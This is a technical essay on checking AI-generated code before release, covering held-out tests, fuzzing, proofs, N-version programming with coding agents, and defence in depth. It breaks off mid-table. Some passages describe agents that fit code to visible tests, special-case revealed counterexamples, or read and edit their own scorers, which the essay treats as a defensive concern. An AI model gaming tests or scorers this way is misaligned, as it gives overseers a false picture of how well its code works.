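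The last row comes from outside the main experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a well-known GCC suite of more than 900 valid programs. Nearly all its held-out failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. But 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same GCC suite, so they weren't held out for this compiler. If it passed those 150, it failed about a third of the other 149, and the 14.5-point gap understates how much worse it did on new tests.

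Part of the gap between visible and held-out scores comes from fitting the code to the visible tests. But combined features are also harder to get right, so a program written without any tests could do worse on the held-out suite too. The researchers partly checked this by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points and several others barely changed. Holding back a random part of the visible suite would isolate the effect of fitting, because both parts would be equally hard.

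A team deciding on a release doesn't need that distinction, because the visible result overstates how well the program works in both cases. The overstatement may be smaller for newer models, since the models studied date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps.

### Held-out tests

Held-out tests make the calculation valid again because they had no influence on the program. However many candidates the generator tried, and however closely it fitted the visible tests, the final code has a fixed failure rate $p$ and passes $n$ fresh random inputs with probability $(1 - p)^n$. Passing 200 held-out tests supports the 1.49% bound if their inputs are drawn from real use and their expected values are correct. SpecBench's held-out tests cover deliberately chosen feature combinations, so passing them all wouldn't support such a bound.

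The tests have to be stored where the agent can't access them, because an agent that can run commands may find them on disk even if they aren't in the prompt. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark with two scorers for each task. The agent can read one, and sometimes edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data the agent can't access. A release gate can use the same arrangement. Publishing the tests would remove this protection, because they could end up in the next model's training data.

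Reusing the held-out tests after a failure is a harder problem, because the revised code is no longer independent of them. If the gate reports only "pass" or "fail", the effect is small and easy to calculate. Every result before the first pass is "fail", so the generator could have produced the same list of attempts in advance, and the correction for $N$ candidates applies. Twenty attempts on 200 tests double the bound, from about 1.5% to 3%.

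Developers usually want to know what went wrong, but the more detail they get, the sooner the held-out suite loses its value. In the scheme that Sion and April propose, the generator receives a minimal counterexample, consisting of an input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated. It never receives the test code or a suggested repair, and the number of rounds is limited. The counterexample is enough to fix the fault, but it also reveals a held-out input, and the generator could pass the test by writing a special case for that input without fixing the fault. Over enough rounds, the counterexamples make the held-out suite visible to the generator.

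The simplest remedy is to replace tests as they are used. Each revealed test can move to the visible suite, where it guards against the same fault coming back, and a new hidden test takes its place. A service that records its traffic gets new inputs every day, although someone still has to work out the correct outputs. Where tests take a lot of work to create, a team can keep a small final set that it runs once, just before release. If the code fails that run, the team needs a new final set.

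### Fuzzing and residual risk

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues apply the expression $(1 - p)^n$ to any scheme that draws its inputs independently from one distribution, and they include randomised fuzzing. If a fuzzer generates every input afresh, ten million inputs without a crash ($n$ = 10,000,000) support the claim that the crash rate is below three in ten million. The formula doesn't justify that claim for a coverage-guided fuzzer, which builds its inputs from earlier ones, so they are not independent and their distribution shifts during the run.

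Even for the simple kind, the result would be a failure rate for the fuzzer's inputs only. Customers send mostly valid messages and fuzzers generate mostly broken ones, so the rate in use could be higher or lower. A failure rate doesn't describe the risk from attackers, because they can send the same harmful message every time, however rare it is in a random sample.

Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, has proposed a more suitable quantity, the discovery probability. This is the chance that the next input the fuzzer generates will do something that no earlier input did, such as take a new path through the code. His estimate borrows from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once to judge how many remain unseen. If $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one of the $n$ inputs has taken, then

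$$\text{discovery probability} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The estimate treats one of the $n$ inputs, picked at random, as if it had come last. That input would have found a new path only if no other input took the same path, and the chance of picking such an input is $f_1/n$. With ten million inputs and 50 paths taken once, the estimate is five in a million.

If any input that exposes a new bug must also take a new path, the chance of finding a bug with the next input can't exceed the discovery probability. The team can use this limit to decide whether to keep fuzzing. At a discovery probability of five in a million, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second should still reach a new path every few minutes, so stopping would be premature. The estimate needs adjusting for coverage-guided fuzzers, because their chance of reaching a given bug can grow as they collect better inputs. Böhme and his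 colleagues found that the simple estimate can be far too low for these fuzzers.

The estimate's usefulness also depends on how "new" is defined. Triggering the memory fault in buffa required a large message that reached little or no new code. For a fuzzer that tracks only branches, the discovery probability could therefore have been practically zero while the fault remained.

### Proof

A formal proof covers every input rather than a sample. Someone states mathematically what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the reasoning showing it does so is valid. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of binary search in Java's standard library, which added two positions before halving the sum. The sum could overflow, but nobody noticed for nearly a decade because the test inputs were never large enough. A proof covering all array sizes would have had to account for the overflow.

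The varint round trip has a proof short enough to read. For a number $n$ below 128, the encoder writes one byte with the value $n$, and the decoder returns it. For a larger number, the encoder writes $n \bmod 128$ with the continuation bit set, then encodes $\lfloor n/128 \rfloor$, the whole part of $n/128$. The decoder takes the first piece and adds 128 times whatever it decodes from the rest. If the round trip works for the smaller number $\lfloor n/128 \rfloor$, the decoder returns

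$$(n \bmod 128) + 128 \lfloor n/128 \rfloor = n$$

So it works for $n$ too, and by repeating the step, for every number. This covers all 2⁶⁴ values.

Proofs for ordinary generated code are much harder to get. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 small tasks in Lean 4, a language with a built-in proof checker. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct or find a counterexample. It proved 29 of the 142 programs that passed their tests, and found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the other 113. On a second benchmark of 153 tasks, it proved one program. An unproved program may still be correct, so these figures measure the model's skill at proof more than the quality of its code. Newer models may prove many more. For now, a team can reserve proof for small, critical properties, such as a decoder never reading past the end of its input.

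A proof also depends on its assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini list two weaknesses. First, the proof may contain an error, in which case it gives no information about how often the program fails. Proof checkers have made such errors less likely. Second, a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real compiler, hardware or incoming data may differ from that description. In their 2011 article, they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

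The specification is the assumption most likely to cause trouble with the decoder. A very similar argument would also validly prove the round trip for an encoder and decoder that share the wrong byte order. To rule that out, someone has to read the byte order correctly from the official description and include it in the statement to be proved.

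## N-version programming and the limits of agreement

A second reader may notice what the first misread, so it makes sense to have several people or models work from the specification separately and compare their results. N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in 1977, does this with whole programs. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another, and the system compares the programs' outputs or votes on them.

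Writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one, so for decades N-version programming was used mostly in aircraft, railways and other safety-critical systems. A generator can now write the second and third programs for very little. The older objection remains that programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Voting and comparing

Avizienis and Chen wanted to keep a system running despite its faults. All the versions run in parallel on each input, and a small program called a voter returns the majority answer. A release gate can instead use the versions for differential testing, and then only one needs to ship.

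The two uses fail in different circumstances. Here is what happens with three varint decoders and the input AC 02, for which the right answer is 300:

| Outputs | Vote at run time | Comparison before release |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 5634 | Returns 300 | Shows a difference |
| 300, 5634, 5634 | Returns 5634 | Shows a difference |
| 300, 428, 5634 | No majority | Shows a difference |
| 5634, 5634, 5634 | Returns 5634 | Shows nothing |

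In the second row, two faulty decoders outvote the correct one. The comparison still works there, because one dissenting program is enough to make somebody look up the byte order. With two programs, a comparison passes a fault only if both programs make the same error on every test input that triggers it. (It also passes a fault that no test input triggers, but so does any other test.)

Some safety systems compare the outputs of two programs at run time instead of voting. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for a set time. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs for signalling, and the signals turned red if the two disagreed. This approach works for systems that have a safe state to fall back on.

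The case for all of these arrangements depends on how often the versions fail together. If three versions each fail on a share $p$ of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on the same input with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

For $p$ = 0.001, that is three in a million, so three mediocre programs would together make one very good one. Some advocates of the method concluded that each version would need less testing.

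### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption statistically. They had 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each write the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It produces 241 yes-or-no results for each input, and the researchers counted the input as a failure if any result was wrong.

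Each student received fifteen worked examples and then had to write a program that passed 200 random tests. Each student got a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed faults that several programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been run on several million tests in an earlier experiment.

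Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. To find out how many to expect under independence, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. The chance that no program fails on an input is

$$P_0 = (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_{27})$$

A similar expression gives $P_1$, the chance that exactly one program fails, so the chance of a coincident failure is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of coincident failures at 127, about a tenth of what Knight and Leveson observed. On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

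About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One of the conditions depends on whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can check by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The counts differed because the programs' algorithms differed in other ways, but the first program failed every time the second did.

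Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they give different answers in borderline cases. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared mistake doesn't always lead to many coincident failures.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and said so in a questionnaire. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged. A common teacher didn't explain the faults either, since all the shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

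### The critics

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that this wasn't N-version programming as they practised it. They described the students' process as casual, the testing as inadequate and the problem as too small to allow much diversity. Their counterexample was their own study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

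Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and some in their experiment did, even when the faults were in unrelated parts of the code. The six-language study published no failure rates, so nobody could test whether its programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed much of the design, including intermediate values that every program had to compute, which left the teams little room to differ.

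In response to the charge of poor quality, they pointed out that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, far below the published failure rates for earlier UCLA programs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, at least on the narrow question they tested. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs and that it didn't show N-version programming to be useless. Their critics could have run the same statistical test on the results of a stricter process to show that it makes failures independent, but they didn't.

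Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, so the experiment shouldn't have counted every coincident failure as a system failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of an interceptor in use, but Joseph's objection carries more weight for a release gate. If two programs fail in different ways before release, their outputs disagree, and the disagreement exposes both faults.

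### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a general reason to expect this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write a program to a given specification, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share whose programs would fail on input $x$. A high $\theta(x)$ means the input is hard. For most inputs to the varint decoder, $\theta(x)$ is practically zero, but it might be considerable for an unusual case like an eleven-byte number.

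Now pick two programmers at random, with no contact between them, and pick an input $x$. The first program fails on it with probability $\theta(x)$ and so does the second, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The second step is the definition of variance. $E[\theta]$ is the average failure rate of a single program, so $E[\theta]^2$ is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount by which this underestimates the actual rate. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input. So the programs fail independently only if practically every input is equally hard, which we shouldn't expect of any real problem.

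Say that $\theta$ is 0.3 on one input in a thousand and 0 on all the others:

- A single program fails with probability 0.3 × 0.001 = 3 × 10⁻⁴.
- Independence predicts that two fail together with probability (3 × 10⁻⁴)² = 9 × 10⁻⁸.
- They actually fail together with probability 0.3² × 0.001 = 9 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times more often.

In this example, if the first program fails on an input, that input must be one of the hard ones, so the second program has a 30% chance of failing on it too, even though the programmers didn't copy each other or share a textbook.

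In the same model, voting can help very little. On a hard input, at least two programs out of three fail with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, so the vote lowers the overall failure rate only from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If more than half of programmers get an input wrong, voting raises the failure rate on that input. At $\theta$ = 0.6, the majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding more programs raises it further. Comparing the programs' outputs works better, because a comparison misses an error only if every program makes it. With three programs and $\theta$ = 0.3, that happens on at most 0.3³ = 2.7% of hard inputs.

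How the 30% arises also matters for a gate. If 30% of programmers misunderstand something and get all the hard inputs wrong in the same way, a faulty program has a 30% chance of being paired with another that has the same fault, and no number of test inputs will reveal a difference between them. If instead every programmer gets a different 30% of the hard inputs wrong, any two programs will disagree on some of them, and a long enough test will show it. $\theta$ is identical in the two cases, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same result for both.

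$\theta$ is also usually unknown. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model's parameters are so hard to estimate that an engineer can't readily use it to determine how far a particular system falls short of independence. Measuring coincident failures directly is no easier when the software must be extremely reliable, because it takes even longer than testing a single program, which is already impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

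### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from a different method of development, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. With $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the two methods, a covariance takes the place of the variance:

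$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. If one input in a thousand is hard for method A, as before, and a different one in a thousand is equally hard for method B, the programs never fail together, and the covariance is −9 × 10⁻⁸, which exactly cancels the first term.

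Two varint decoders might fail in different ways. One, written in C, mistakenly assembles the number in a 32-bit variable and loses the top half of large values. The other, written in Python, uses integers of unlimited size, so it can't lose those bits, but it may return numbers too big for 64 bits when it should reject them. Neither decoder is prone to the other's error. Using two languages doesn't protect against byte-order errors, though, because a programmer can misread "little-endian" just as easily in either one.

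In practice, it is hard to find methods whose programs tend to fail on different inputs. A team can easily change the programming language or the wording of a prompt, but it can't tell whether that changed $\theta$ without counting failures.

### The experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models, running in five agent systems such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to produce 69 programs, one per model in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification word for word, with fifteen examples and the function for comparing numbers.

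Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case screen. For 12 of the others, the agent did not deliver the requested file. Five crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs then ran on a million more inputs, and 27 of them had no failures. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is above 90 degrees, but the circumcircle can be much larger if the triangle is flat. The smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5,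 1) has a radius of 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in models from several vendors. Ron and colleagues compared the inputs on which each pair of programs failed. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems helped only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the failures matched exactly in 65% of those from the same agent system and 55% of those from different ones.

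The paper traces most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems to overstate the specification's role, at least for the circles. "Fits inside a circle of this radius" has one meaning, and the programs got it wrong because the geometry is tricky. A pair of conditions about angles is a better example of ambiguity. In exact arithmetic, a program can measure an angle from the inside or the outside and get the same result. But the supplied comparison function ignores differences that are small relative to the numbers compared, so the choice can matter when values are very close. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outside angle and gave different answers from the reference program in such cases.

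Whether those answers are failures depends on the reference program, which Ron and colleagues wrote themselves in Python and checked with 82 tests. Every failure in the experiment is a disagreement with that program. If it contained a misreading that all the agents shared, nobody would have seen a failure, and if it had used the circumcircle, the correct programs would have counted as faulty. The circle result holds regardless of the reference, because a reader can check the geometry. The angle answers are more fairly described as different from the reference than as wrong.

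### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took each group's majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. They present this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents.

The published figures fit together if 18 of the 48 programs share the circle fault and all fail on the same 419 inputs. This reading reproduces both the average of 130.99 failures per group and the exact number of groups without failures, 11,844. In that case, the shared fault contributes 18/48 × 419, or about 157, to the average of 387 failures per program. The other faults contribute the remaining 230, mostly from a single program that failed 10,469 times.

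Voting removed almost all of the 230, which came from mistakes that one program made alone. It reduced the 157, which came from the mistake that 18 programs shared, only to 131, because nearly a third of the groups contain at least two of those programs.

The original experiment provides a useful comparison. Counting from its published table of multiple failures, and treating the agents' programs in the same way, the averages per million inputs are:

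| | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 387 |
| Two programs chosen at random both fail | 13 | 57 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but three of them voting together did worse than three of the students'. Voting cut the students' failure rate by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of 3. The comparison covers one small problem and uses two different reference programs, and a single widespread mistake about circles accounts for nearly all of the agents' figure. Still, it shows how a generator can produce better individual programs while reducing the benefit of adding a second and third.

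### Twelve models and 224 problems

A larger study from July 2026 reaches a similar conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest.

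If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests independently, they should have about $F_1F_2/T$ failed tests in common. For example, two programs that each fail three tests out of ten should share 0.9 failed tests on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts, and on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, 72% did. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so the excess includes the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, where some inputs are hard for everybody, but the cause makes no difference to a team that plans to rely on agreement.

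The researchers also calculated how much of the benefit of independence a majority vote achieves. If $r_1$ is the average reliability of the individual programs, $r_{\text{vote}}$ the reliability of the group, and $r_{\text{ind}}$ what the group would achieve with independent failures, the measure is

$$\frac{r_{\text{vote}} - r_1}{r_{\text{ind}} - r_1}$$

The measure was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Reliability, meaning the share of problems on which a program or group passed every test, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. When all three programs came from the same model, the measure fell to 0.27. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped.

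The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and no combination beat it. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' data, none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex had any failures. A team that knows which model is best for its task may therefore do better to use that model alone than to combine it with others. But the team needs test results from an oracle it trusts to identify the best model, and people usually consider voting because they have too few such results.

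Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand, from fifteen of the problems, and found that programs that looked diverse often shared a flaw. For one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw: they calculated with overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout. A gate can still flag such programs when they fail on different tests, because they then disagree somewhere, and that is enough to prompt an investigation.

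Most of the twelve models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and the researchers chose problems that models solve only some of the time, so the 0.43 may not apply to stronger models. In this study, the stronger models' failures had less in common with those of the other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### Disagreement as an error signal

Long before language models, some engineers proposed writing two versions of a program, mainly to save testers the work of finding expected values. They would run both on a huge number of inputs and assume that matching outputs were right. Knight and Leveson mention two early experiments that did this, and note that the method would have missed any error both versions shared.

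Researchers have revived the idea for generated code. Valentin and colleagues, who asked how likely a program is to be right on a typical input, propose estimating this from how often a model's programs disagree with one another. The reasoning is short. When two programs give different outputs and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. Let $e$ be the average chance that a generated program is wrong on a typical input, and $d$ the chance that two of them disagree. Then $d$ is at most $e + e$, so

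$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

Disagreement between programs gives a lower bound on their error rate without an oracle. If pairs of varint decoders from the same generator disagree on 2% of inputs on average, the generator's decoders are wrong on at least 1% of inputs on average, because at least one decoder must be wrong whenever two disagree.

The bound works in one direction only. A generator whose decoders all reverse the byte order has $d = 0$ and could be wrong on nearly every number above 127. If $c$ is the chance that two programs are wrong together and give the same wrong output, and they never fail together in different ways, the exact relation is

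$$e = \frac{d}{2} + c$$

This method therefore can't detect Eckhardt and Lee's coincident failures. For the 48 agent programs, assuming that programs that failed together gave the same output, disagreement alone would have put the average failure rate at no less than 331 per million. The true rate was 387, and the difference of about 56 per million is the rate at which a random pair fails on the same input. The estimate is good for a method that needs no expected values, though one very bad program caused most of the disagreement.

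A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, and sometimes, as with the padded input 80 00, it shows only a gap in the specification. Shared faults can also point to such gaps. Ron and colleagues suggest using these faults to find and repair ambiguous passages in a specification, but this is still only a proposal.

Other systems use agreement to select a program before release, for example by generating many candidates and keeping one that behaves like most of the others. Like any vote, this method fails when most candidates are wrong in the same way, because it discards the correct ones.

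### Whether correlated versions are worth having

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the evidence from human-written programs in *Modelling software design diversity*. They found that diverse versions can clearly be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but there was no agreement on how much, and it was hard to say how reliable any particular system was. The studies of machine-generated programs closely match these findings.

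The case for run-time voting is weak in ordinary software. Running three versions takes three times the computing power, and someone has to maintain all of them and the voter. Voting protects against mistakes that only one version makes, but good testing of a single version removes many of those too. Knight and Leveson complained that almost nobody had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on testing or formal verification. Machine generation has made the versions cheaper to write, but the costs of running and maintaining them remain.

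Comparing programs works much better as a test before release. Each of the 16 agent programs whose only fault was the circle mistake can be compared over the million inputs with another program picked at random from the 48. The comparison shows no difference in 15 of the 47 possible pairings, or about 32%. The chance of seeing no difference falls to about 10% with two other programs and about 0.2% with five. One correct program among the five is enough to expose the mistake, whereas a vote needs a correct majority. However, each added program brings its own faults, which makes more work for whoever investigates the differences.

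These percentages depend on 30 of the 48 programs being free of the circle mistake. If all the programs come from one model that nearly always makes a certain mistake, adding even fifty more won't help much. A team should therefore draw the versions from different models before varying the languages and prompts. It can also ask for a different method, as Littlewood and Miller's result suggests. For the circle condition, a second program could try thousands of possible centres on a fine grid, checking whether all three points lie within the radius of each. It would be slow and slightly inaccurate at the edges, but it would not need to compute a circumcircle.

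The record should then state what the agreement consists of. "Five programs from four vendors agreed on a million inputs" is useful evidence that none of them contains a careless slip of its own on inputs like those, but weak evidence about the parts of the problem that are hard for everyone. For those parts, a single expected value from a different source can be more useful than another ten programs. For example, anyone can confirm with a pencil in a minute that the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0). A test case with those three points and a radius of 6 should catch the circle mistake in all 18 programs.

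## Combining layers as defence in depth

Checking five agreeing programs against one hand-computed value helps because the two kinds of evidence tend to miss different faults. The three layers of a release gate rely on the same effect. If a varint decoder reverses its pieces, an expected-value test catches the fault but fuzzing misses it. If the decoder reads past the end of its data, it passes the expected-value tests but fails under a fuzzer. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, which means placing several different barriers in series so that no single failure causes harm.

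### Five levels in a nuclear plant

A typical water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment. According to the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, barriers alone can't assure safety, because the barriers need protection too. The report describes five levels of defence, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

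1. Prevent abnormal operation, through cautious design and high-quality construction.
2. Detect abnormal operation and bring it under control.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, using dedicated safety systems.
4. Limit severe accidents that go beyond the design.
5. Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material, through an emergency response outside the plant.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels. Prevention comes first because a plant generally performs worse and less predictably once it leaves normal conditions.

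The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one doesn't disable the next. A fire or an earthquake can cause an accident and also disable the equipment needed to respond, so reactor designers keep redundant safety systems physically apart. They also use different kinds of equipment, in case one kind has a design fault. Where independent levels aren't feasible, as with the sudden failure of the pressure vessel, they take extra precautions in materials, inspection and safety margins.

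Independence also makes reliability easier to measure. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand, and a few hundred trials are enough to measure each barrier's failure rate. The IAEA makes this argument in general terms, and adds that when levels are fewer or less independent, each must be so reliable that failure data are scarce. It lists software reliability and common-cause effects among the factors that are hard to quantify.

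The best-known picture of successive barriers grew out of this nuclear work. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how, in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and the psychologist James Reason put holes in them. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) later compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from operators' mistakes, and others from what Reason calls latent conditions, such as an unworkable procedure. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years, but people can find and fix them before they contribute to an accident. A release gate can have them too, such as an overly wide tolerance or a list of exceptions that nobody has reviewed.

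The Swiss cheese model fits software tests imperfectly. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, but the holes in a frozen test suite stay where they are. The suite will miss the same fault every time, and a generator that keeps revising its code until every test passes may well produce code with such a fault. Fuzzing differs because each run tries new inputs.

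Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 student programs, objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as a picture that people with very different expertise can share. They also quote Reason's view that no experiment could refute it and that he never meant it as that kind of scientific model. This is a fair defence, but it means a team can't use the model to estimate how many faults will get through.

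### How far three test layers fit

The three layers are meant to detect different faults, as diverse barriers should. But they all act before release and in the same way, by detecting faults so that the gate can block the program. In the nuclear scheme, they would all belong at about the second level. The first level would be measures that prevent faults, such as a clear specification or a memory-safe language like Rust. Nothing in the gate corresponds to the last three levels.

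*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the physical barriers protecting nuclear sites aren't independent, because they all serve to detect or delay, and somebody still has to respond. Having several barriers provides redundancy for those functions, but not an overall defence in depth. The three test layers also share a response, so a configuration error that makes the server ignore failed tests would make them all useless at once. They may share a specification too, in which case one misreading could affect every expected result.

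### Techniques that miss different faults

How many faults get past two checks depends on how much their misses overlap. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the mathematics of N-version programming to this question, with faults in place of inputs. Let $\theta_A(i)$ and $\theta_B(i)$ be the chances that techniques $A$ and $B$ miss fault $i$. If the two techniques miss independently for each particular fault, the chance that both miss a fault picked at random is $E[\theta_A\theta_B]$. This equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. A second round of the same technique therefore nearly always finds fewer faults than the product alone would imply, while two different techniques can find more if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy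 for the other.

The researchers illustrated this with an earlier experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults, taken from mistakes found at real contractors. The analysis covered 27 students who looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 who looked by running tests. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of the faults would remain after two rounds of work:

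| | Read twice | Tested twice | Read once, tested once | The same, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

Combining testing with code reading worked best for both programs. In the second program, the combination also did better than it would have if the two techniques had missed faults independently, because the faults that were hard to find by testing were different from those that were hard to find by reading. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while only 15% of readers missed it, and 81% of readers missed another fault that only 28% of testers missed.

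There is a general result behind this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \sqrt{E[\theta_A^2]\;E[\theta_B^2]}$$

so if two rounds of $A$ would leave as many faults as two rounds of $B$, one round of each leaves no more than either, and normally fewer. Under similar conditions, a team with time for five rounds and three techniques should split them 2, 2 and 1. The condition matters, because a different technique that is much weaker may add less than another round of a strong one.

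In real projects, nobody can estimate a miss rate for every fault, since most faults turn up only once. Littlewood and colleagues therefore tried grouping them. Four of the sixteen railway faults involved labels for train routes. Readers missed 70% of these and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. The researchers used only these four rates and the share of faults in each group to predict that 18.8% of faults would survive one round of each technique, compared with 18.9% in the full data. The agreement was partly luck, because the two techniques' misses were almost unrelated within each group. For two rounds of reading, the grouped estimate was too optimistic, at 20.7% compared with 24.4%.

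### The escape model

The same method works for a gate with three layers. Divide the possible faults into classes, and let $w_c$ be the share of faults in class $c$ and $m_{l,c}$ the chance that layer $l$ misses a fault of that class. Then

$$P(\text{escape}) = \sum_c w_c \prod_l m_{l,c}$$

This calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates for each class, then averages the products over the classes. It assumes that the layers miss independently within a class.

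Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a generator's faults produce wrong values, 30% are incompatibilities, and 20% mishandle bad input. Expected values catch 90%, 30% and 5% of these classes, compatibility tests catch 60%, 90% and 5%, and malformed-input tests catch 5%, 10% and 80%. The table converts these into miss rates:

| Fault class | Share of faults | Missed by expected values | Missed by compatibility tests | Missed by malformed-input tests | Missed by all three | Contribution to escapes |
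|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
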